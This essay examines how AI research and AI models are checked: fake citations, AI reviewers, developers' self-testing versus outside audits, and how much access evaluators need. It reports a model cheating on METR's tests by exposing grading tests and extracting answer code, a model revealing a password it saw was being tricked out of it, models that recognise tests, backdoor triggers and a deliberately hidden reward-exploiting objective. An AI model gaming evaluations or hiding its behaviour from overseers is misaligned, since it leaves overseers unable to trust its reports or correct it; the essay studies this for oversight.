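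Some authors don't check even the parts of their papers that take a minute to verify. An independent analysis found that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 cited a work that doesn't exist. Chatbots sometimes make up plausible references, and the conference had told its reviewers to look out for them. The NeurIPS board replied that about 1.1% of papers might be affected and that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. For instance, an author might have given a chatbot part of a real citation and asked it to format the rest.

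*Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that references are evidence for a paper's claims, and that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results. She accepts that honest mistakes happen, and gives the example of a friend who asked a chatbot to tidy up a correct list of references just before a deadline. The chatbot added a nonexistent paper with the friend as an author. But machine learning researchers know that chatbots do this, so she thinks those who don't check show how little they care about getting facts right. She doesn't much mind whether NeurIPS lets authors correct their 2025 papers, and mainly wants a clear warning for the future.

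One of her readers suggested rejecting everything else that the senior author had submitted. Another suggested letting authors resubmit if they proved that the rest of the paper was sound. A third thought the real problem was that researchers cite many papers out of habit, to support statements that need no support.

The board is right that a fake reference doesn't make a theorem false, but it does suggest that nobody checked the chatbot's work. Reviewers can't find out as quickly whether anyone checked the data analysis. A conference could automatically look up every reference on submission and return papers that fail the check. This would take little effort, and the conference wouldn't have to guess at anyone's motives.

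### AI systems as reviewers

If there are too few people to check AI's work, AI could do some of the checking. AAAI has tried AI reviews alongside human ones. How well this works depends on how many errors an AI reviewer finds and how many of its warnings are false alarms.

Son and colleagues tested whether AI models could find errors in research in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), using 83 published papers with 91 known errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its warnings matched a known error, although some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed.

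Later that year, Bianchi and colleagues had much better results in *To Err Is Human*. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. Human experts examined 316 of its warnings and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of these mistakes were minor. The results were better partly because the model was better and partly because the task was easier, since the second study counted any real mistake as a success, while the first counted only those on its list. The 83.2% also doesn't measure how many mistakes GPT-5 missed.

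The human reviewers in the BMJ experiment found about 29% of the planted errors, but the papers and errors were too different for a fair comparison with the models. Today's models are also considerably stronger than the ones in either study, and they are very likely already useful for finding slips in algebra and arithmetic.

### Can a developer's AI check the developer's AI?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. The model that found the proofs also translated them into Lean, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Whether one AI system can independently review another from the same company depends a good deal on the task.

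A company that uses one of its AI systems to review research produced by another has a conflict of interest. It gains if the review is favourable, and it chooses the reviewing model, writes the instructions and decides which reviews to publish. The two systems have probably also learned from much of the same data, so they may have the same blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. But the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies, so using a rival's model would reduce the conflict of interest more than the shared blind spots.

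It often doesn't matter where a criticism comes from, because readers can check it themselves. If an AI reviewer says that a minus sign on page 12 should be a plus, the reader can turn to page 12. In the August release, the kernel would have rejected a bad proof from anyone, including OpenAI's model, so an outsider only had to check that the model had translated the statements faithfully.

This argument applies to an AI reviewer's objections but not to its approval. A reader can check a specific mistake, but can't tell whether a report of no mistakes came from a careful search or a lenient one. So a developer has good reason to run its own AI reviewers before it publishes, and OpenAI might have caught its sign error that way. But outsiders should give a clean report little weight unless they can repeat the review with a model and instructions of their own choosing.

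## Why not rely on AI companies' own tests?

A developer that tests its own model has much the same conflict of interest as one whose AI reviews its own proofs. But outsiders can't verify a chatbot's safety with a proof checker, as they could a proof, so they have to decide how far to trust the developer's account.

There are good reasons to trust a developer's own tests. Its staff know the model best and usually have far more computing power than an outside evaluator. The developer also has a reason to test carefully, because a disaster would hurt the company.

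Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI companies' own tests are enough. People who work closely together tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings, so a company's testers may miss the same problems as their colleagues. A company that wants to launch on time may also press its safety team to test less or approve the model early. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) quotes him saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

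Companies could publish more, but some details should stay secret, such as exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon. Readers without expert knowledge would struggle to understand others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors for AI who, like financial auditors, would inspect confidential material and publish a conclusion.

### What a pass is worth

The value of a test result depends on how strict the tester is. Imagine that 10% of AI systems have a serious flaw and two testers each examine 1,000 systems. The strict tester flags 80% of the flawed systems and passes 95% of the sound ones, while the lenient tester flags 20% of the flawed systems and passes 99% of the sound ones.

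| | Strict tester | Lenient tester |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems that pass (of 100) | 20 | 80 |
| Sound systems that pass (of 900) | 855 | 891 |
| Chance that a system that passed is flawed | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Chance that a system that failed is flawed | 64% | 69% |

The 2.3% is 20 flawed systems out of the 875 that the strict tester passed, and the 8.2% is 80 out of the 971 that the lenient tester passed. The chance of a flaw was 10% before any test, so the strict tester's approval lowers it greatly and the lenient tester's lowers it only slightly.

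Readers often don't know how strict a tester was. If they think strict and lenient testers are equally likely, they should estimate a 5.4% chance of a flaw after a pass, which is too high for a strict tester and too low for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues expect this to distort the market, because a careful developer pays for thorough testing while a careless rival can make similar claims more cheaply.

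A lenient tester rarely reports problems, so when she does report one, her report is at least as convincing as a strict tester's. We should therefore usually believe a company that announces a serious problem with its own model.

A company that fears a scandal may test harder than a consultancy that hopes for repeat business, so we can't conclude from this arithmetic that company staff are lenient or outsiders strict. We have to look at what each group has done.

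### Accurate scores, chosen by the company

Companies rarely seem to misstate the scores they publish. The research institute Epoch AI tested models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the results with the developers' reported scores. Most of the reported scores were close to Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But other people can easily rerun GPQA, so a company that inflated its score would risk being caught.

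A company can also report accurate scores but leave out less flattering ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published results for its V4 model that put it level with American models about two months old. In April 2026, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result but also ran tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models on CAISI's overall measure. CAISI is not a neutral party, since its government wants to stay ahead of China in AI, and outsiders can't rerun its private tests. Still, how far behind V4 appeared to be depended on who chose the benchmarks.

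In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked at which subjects developers leave out altogether. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested other companies' models as well as their own. The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a thorough account.

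Developers' evaluations of their own models scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The true difference is probably smaller, because Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for these subjects and were unlikely to include papers that ignored them. The scores measure only how much detail a source gave, so a detailed but badly designed test could get full marks.

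Changes over time are more telling, because they show how companies' reporting differs from their own past reports. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Another said companies often ran evaluations only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were required by law.

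Third parties can't fill all these gaps. Only the developer knows how much energy training used, where the data came from, and how it treated the people who screened that data for harmful content. About 8% of the release reports mentioned those workers, and third parties hardly covered them either. Third parties also concentrated on well-known American and Chinese models.

### o3 and FrontierMath

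In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI had built this benchmark from difficult, unpublished mathematics problems so that the answers would not be in any model's training data.

A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

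Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many didn't know that OpenAI was paying. The Decoder reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted mistakes. Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, even without naming it.

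*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch found o3 solved about 10% of the problems after OpenAI released it in April 2025. OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's as well as the 25%, which its research chief attributed to "aggressive test-time compute settings", or letting the model do much more computing on each problem (Gülen, 2025). Epoch suggested that it and OpenAI might also have used different problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 to 290 problems between the versions it compared. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated.

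So the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions it owned. But someone who bought access to o3 because of the headline result would have got a model that solved well under half as many problems. Epoch's test was useful mainly because it used the model that people could buy.

The 50 problems with hidden solutions give only rough protection against a developer that trains on the rest. A model that solves five of them scores 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%, so its score on the other problems would have to be much higher to look suspicious. Disclosing a developer's funding at least lets readers take it into account, and Our World in Data (2026) mentions OpenAI's funding in its notes on FrontierMath scores.

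### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

In one test, OpenAI gave the model a password to keep secret. An attacker asked for a poem whose first letters spelled the password, adding that the password was not "mushroom". Claude Opus 4 offered a poem about mushrooms. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on this set of attacks. In a different attack, Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that someone was trying to trick it, and then revealed the password anyway.

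The two companies' models had different weaknesses. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less and made more mistakes. Each company could therefore design an honest test that favoured its own models, Anthropic by counting only false answers and OpenAI by counting only unhelpful refusals.

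According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but had more concerns about the other three OpenAI models it tested. Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a rival, so its praise for o3 deserves some weight.

The exercise also showed how a company's tests can fit its own models. OpenAI's staff had written the prompts for one test by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, then gave the same prompts to Claude. The Claude models did even better than o3. OpenAI warned that the comparison was unfair because Claude might have other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. A developer that tests only its own models might never notice this problem.

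But OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings largely matched its own results and research priorities, although Anthropic had also tried less familiar scenarios, such as whistleblowing. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the exercise couldn't have affected the decision to release any of them. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature". Rivals also have a stake in the results, because each gains when the other looks bad and both gain if the public decides that the industry can police itself.

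### What outside evaluation costs

Developers argue that most outsiders lack the means to run some tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing it, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious expert could make it by training it further. The company did this training itself, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skill for it. It then spent several weeks going through its methods and results with outside reviewers. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

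OpenAI has an interest in saying that only companies like itself can run such tests, but its critics concede that expertise is scarce. Kahn writes that AI companies often lure away the few people with the right mix of skills. Brundage proposes building teams of people who each have part of the knowledge, such as accountants, security testers and academics. Outside review can also help when the developer has more expertise. The gpt-oss reviewers, for example, found things to improve without running the experiment themselves.

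*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) supports outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety policies, but lists several drawbacks. Reviewers may leak secrets, and the work takes staff time and money. Employees may stop putting their worries in writing if they expect an outsider to read them. The paper argues that companies can reduce these risks as they do in other kinds of audit, such as by monitoring reviewers and choosing competent ones. Brundage and colleagues write that if only some developers pay for audits, the responsible ones may fall behind rivals that don't.

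A weak outside review can also do harm by making people too confident. Suppose a system passes a test by the lenient tester from the example above, and someone assumes the tester was strict. She will put the chance of a serious flaw at 2.3% when it is really 8.2%. With no test, she would have said 10%, which is closer to the truth. This is a strong argument against outside reviews when the reviewers don't disclose how strict they were, but it applies just as much to a company's own tests.

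### A model that cheated on its test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows that a skilled outside evaluator can also fail. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. But METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

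METR's estimate depended enormously on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to bathroom scales that give your weight as 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

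METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside opinion relied in part on the company's own numbers. METR's conclusion was also weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below "High", the second-highest level of concern about AI self-improvement, while METR said only that it didn't believe the model had reached the highest level, "Critical".

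METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because the model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. This suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators testing a model before release can't tell whether it behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour unless they have deep access to the company's systems.

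OpenAI's staff would have faced the same cheating if they had run METR's tests, so it suggests that nobody had a reliable method for measuring this model, rather than that insiders measure better. METR published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them, which a company preparing to launch a product would have less reason to do. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

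### Is it too early for audits?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that plans to audit AI companies are premature. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Her argument concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems. An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and that none covers all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its intentions because it learned in training to pass such tests.

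Cotra wants outsiders, not just the companies, to evaluate AI systems. She wants them to work more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Other researchers could reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

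This conflicts with part of Brundage and colleagues' proposal, in which auditors would see confidential material and publish a conclusion that readers largely had to take on trust. Cotra thinks readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Her approach is better suited to a subject on which competent people disagree about what the evidence means, but it has limits where the evidence is secret or dangerous. Cotra offers METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident at OpenAI as a good example of openness, yet even then METR did not publish its prompts or code.

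Her objection is also much stronger for some claims than for others. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if those tests provide little evidence about safety. Brundage and colleagues also want standards to audit against, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to do first. Early audits might help show where standards are missing, if auditors can say "we could not tell" as plainly as METR did.

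### Confirming, challenging and helping

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a middle position between leaving evaluation to the companies and requiring outside audits. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal work but not replace it. It lists three functions for outside assessments, each with different limitations.

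| Function | What the outsiders do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the company's tests, or review its methods and reasoning | May share the blind spots of the original tests |
| Robustness | Use methods of their own, or attack the safeguards | Takes more time and depends heavily on the testers' skill |
| Supplementation | Supply knowledge or staff that the company lacks | Usually doesn't check the company's claims |

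Outsiders can check a company's results by rerunning its tests, which may reveal a coding error or show that a small change in wording alters the result. They can also review the methods, asking, for example, whether a hacking contest measures the ability to attack real systems or just to solve puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review on paper can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. Reviewers can also examine the whole argument for releasing a model, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

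The invented example shows why robustness testing can add more than rerunning the same tests. If a system passes the strict tester and then a second, equally strict tester that uses different methods and misses different flaws, the chance that it has a serious flaw falls from 2.3% to about 0.5%. If the second tester only reruns the first one's tests and gets the same results, the chance stays at 2.3%. Real testers fall somewhere between these two cases. Rerunning a test is still worthwhile when readers doubt that the company did it properly or reported it honestly.

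Having outside experts supplement a company's own tests is useful, but it isn't independent evaluation. OpenAI, for example, invited biologists to test their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer harmful requests. The biologists judged how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This gave OpenAI information that its own tests might have missed, but the company still decided what the results meant for the release.

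The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far below the level of ability that a company's policy defines as dangerous, while a model near that level may need robustness testing too. This makes sense when good testers are scarce. But the company normally uses its own tests to determine how close the model is. If those tests are too lenient, the company will also conclude that it needs less outside testing.

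## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

A company that agrees to outside tests still decides what the testers can see. At the start of 2024, outsiders who tested the leading models for their developers could mostly just send requests and read the replies, which engineers call black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little.

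A model accepts an almost endless variety of inputs, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. Some faults are practically impossible to find this way. Suppose a saboteur has trained a model to misbehave whenever a request contains five particular words in a particular order. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. A tester who sent a million requests a second would need about three million years to try them all.

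A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. And a developer who knows what her tests contain can correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should at least be able to do black-box testing. Such testing works whatever the model's internal design, and auditors can repeat it cheaply. It also shows them how the system actually behaves, whereas a document might describe an older version or an intended one. Cen and Alur leave open when auditors need more access, so they don't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

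Some companies have argued that looking inside an AI system adds little. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about source code alone, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that is a reason to give auditors the weights as well.

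### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an evaluator can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one working answer is enough. Showing that a model is unable to do it is much harder, because she may not have asked in the right way. Deeper access helps mainly with this second problem.

A modest step up from showing an evaluator only a model's replies is to also show her the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a dangerous request with "Sure, here is how". An evaluator who sees only replies would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once. If she can supply the answer herself and see the probability of each word, she can multiply those probabilities to get the 1 in 10,000 figure from a single query. Such a small chance matters because people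 may send a popular chatbot the same request far more than 10,000 times. But companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, since a skilled analyst can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

An evaluator may also get a version of the model without its safety filters, or one that the developer never trained to refuse. She can then tell whether a model that doesn't help a poisoner lacks the ability or is refusing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only outputs. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which can show that the model was able to do a task it refused.

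Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It can bring out abilities that the original safety training had suppressed, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss before releasing its weights. An evaluator learns most from fine-tuning when customers can retrain the model themselves. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, meaning full access to a model's inner workings, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, meaning partial access. So an evaluator who reports only "grey-box access" hasn't told her readers whether she could fine-tune the model.

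White-box access includes activations, the numbers a model computes internally while handling a request. Researchers can search these for patterns that go with particular behaviour, such as lying. White-box access also includes gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. A program can follow the gradients step by step towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of trying inputs at random.

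Apollo Research (2026) thinks evaluators increasingly need deep access because some models can tell when someone is testing them. A deceptive model with that ability could behave well in every test and differently after release, so its replies would be weak evidence of its intentions. Apollo says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it is preparing to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, so it has an interest in arguing for deep access. Its argument is still good, and METR, which has a similar interest, reached much the same conclusion after GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests.

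An evaluator who has all of a model's weights still can't see how the developer produced it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. An evaluator with this access can check whether the training data included a benchmark's answers, and can look in the internal results for tests that the developer ran but didn't publish.

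Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors. One is that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency toward subversion, which evaluators could partly check from the outside. The others are that training never rewarded subversion, that the model never attempted it while company staff were using it, and that someone would notice if its reasoning turned subversive. To check those, evaluators would need training records, logs of internal use and a close look at the company's monitoring. They would probably also have to question staff, which is one argument for giving some evaluators access like an employee's.

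### Keeping the secrets in

The risk that outsiders will leak secrets grows with their access. An evaluator who understands a model's filters in detail knows how to get around them, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, guarded reading rooms and records of every file a visitor opens. A company can also let evaluators run any analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, and they say it allows every test of the model that full access does.

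A more ambitious method is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that can run agreed tests on confidential material and release only the results. Brundage's non-profit, AVERI, has used one in an audit involving Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's Carly Tryens describes the enclave as a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought such tools still needed to be more efficient with large models and easier to operate. For example, everyone involved had to be online at the same time.

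### Levels for the European code

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate but doesn't explain what any of them involves. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
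| Access to the model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Information about the model | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| Matching standard in the code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

The information covers training data and the company's deployment plans, internal tests and safeguards. For internal tests, minimal information might be a yes or no. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Substantial information would include the company's methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Comprehensive information would include the full reports and transcripts, so evaluators could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from too little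 effort in testing it.

The levels give companies and evaluators a badly needed common vocabulary. But one weakness they share with the Frontier Model Forum's advice is that the company itself usually judges how much more capable its new model is than earlier ones.

Evaluators also need enough time. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Over a longer period, however, the company may keep changing the model, so evaluators may end up testing something rather different from what it releases.

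### Four teams and a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how much access matters. The researchers secretly trained a language model to pursue a goal of its own. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model can learn to exploit quirks in the scoring. The researchers first taught their model about a list of these quirks, using documents written for the purpose, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including exploiting quirks it had only read about. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong.

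Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal by combining several methods, including searches of the training data, attacks on the model's behaviour and studies of its internal activations. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its replies, and didn't find the goal.

This fits the case for deeper access, but there were only four teams, and they differed in skill as well as access. The training data also contained documents describing the quirks, which made the quirks much easier to find for anyone who could search it. If a model picked up a bad goal by accident, its training data would probably contain no such documents. And because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from their success which of the two a company should provide if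 it provides only one.

### Trading access for data

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varies an auditor's access, data and computing power one at a time. Cen had earlier co-written the defence of black-box access as a minimum. The researchers point out that the long debate over access has neglected the other two, which auditors also need. Their procedure has seven steps, which are easiest to follow with one of their own tasks, detecting whether a language model is lying.

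1. Choose what the auditor has to find out. In this task, it is whether a given reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of success. They used the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.
3. Build a stand-in for the auditor. This is a small neural network, called a probe, which learns from examples that carry the right answer.
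4. Define the resources. Access is how far into the model the probe can see, data is the number of queries with their replies, and compute is the size of the probe.
5. Train and test a probe with every combination of the three.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that score the same.

The lines in the last step are level curves, which join points of equal audit quality just as contour lines on a map join points of equal height. If a level curve passes through both "little access, much data" and "much access, little data", an auditor can trade access for data. If more data never takes her to a higher curve, collecting it is a waste of effort.

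The lie-detection task used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are their sizes in billions of weights). Each model had answered questions about simple facts, sometimes after being told to tell the truth and sometimes after being told to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. With the largest probe, the average scores for the four models were as follows:

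| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and replies | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities too | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer too | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers too | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the table, an auditor who sees only text needs about 1,800 transcripts to reach a score of 0.85, while one who also sees a summary of the word probabilities needs about 560. At that score, a company that refused to reveal the probabilities could make up for it by providing roughly three times as many transcripts.

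Hidden layers are the successive stages of calculation inside a model. More data doesn't easily replace access to them. A probe given 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.92 on average, while one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored only 0.90. Adding further layers improved the score very little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

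The results behind this average differed widely between models. On Qwen, the single layer with 100 transcripts scored 0.98, compared with 0.88 for the 3,000 transcripts. The gap was much smaller on Llama, and both scored 0.93 on Gemma. On Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts did better, scoring 0.88 to the single layer's 0.85. Whether a regulator insists on access to hidden layers or settles for more transcripts could therefore depend on which model it has studied.

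In another task, the auditor had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average results for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, each of which took five numbers and gave a yes or no. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the fairness gap depends only on outputs. If about half of each group gets a yes, increasing the sample from two people per group to 50 reduces the standard error of a simple comparison from 0.5 to 0.1, a larger improvement than seeing the hidden layers would give.

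The remaining task was to catch a developer that cheats. The auditor sends a query, and the developer either reports the model's real response or substitutes its response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changes but still looks plausible. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored 0.50, however much data or computing power she had. Access to the model's raw output improved her result by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the one between them added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier.

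How much access an auditor needs depends heavily on what she is trying to find out. A law that required white-box access for every audit would make companies expose secrets for some tests that don't need that access, while a law that allowed only black-box access would make certain kinds of cheating impossible to catch.

These were simulated audits, and two of the three tasks used classifiers that are tiny compared with a chatbot. The scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. "Compute" meant only the size of the probe, so the results offer little evidence about an evaluator who wants to run a frontier model for weeks. Goyal and colleagues also didn't vary fine-tuning, training data, documents or interviews. Nobody can draw these curves during a real dispute over access, because that requires already having every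 level of access and the right answers.

### From access to a conclusion

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe the access an evaluator gets. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much readers of an evaluation can conclude from it. These four levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as the better outside evaluators already do. They can reach a conclusion about those systems, but they rely on the company for much of their information. At level 2, they also examine the company itself. They see much more confidential material and talk to staff, so they can judge things that testing a released product wouldn't reveal, such as how well the company guards its model weights, how it uses unreleased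 models, and how it makes safety decisions.

Level 3 calls for deeper and longer scrutiny, so that the conclusion depends less on trust. At level 4, auditors would check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company were trying to deceive them. This could provide enough assurance to support a treaty between rival countries that would not believe each other's companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

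The cheating developer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment helps explain why the top levels are so demanding. If the auditor could have trusted the developer, she could have measured the classifiers quite well from their answers alone. She needed to see inside them because the developer might have substituted other answers. Even then, she had to trust the developer to report genuine internal numbers from some input, and a more determined cheat might have faked those too.

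### When full access misleads

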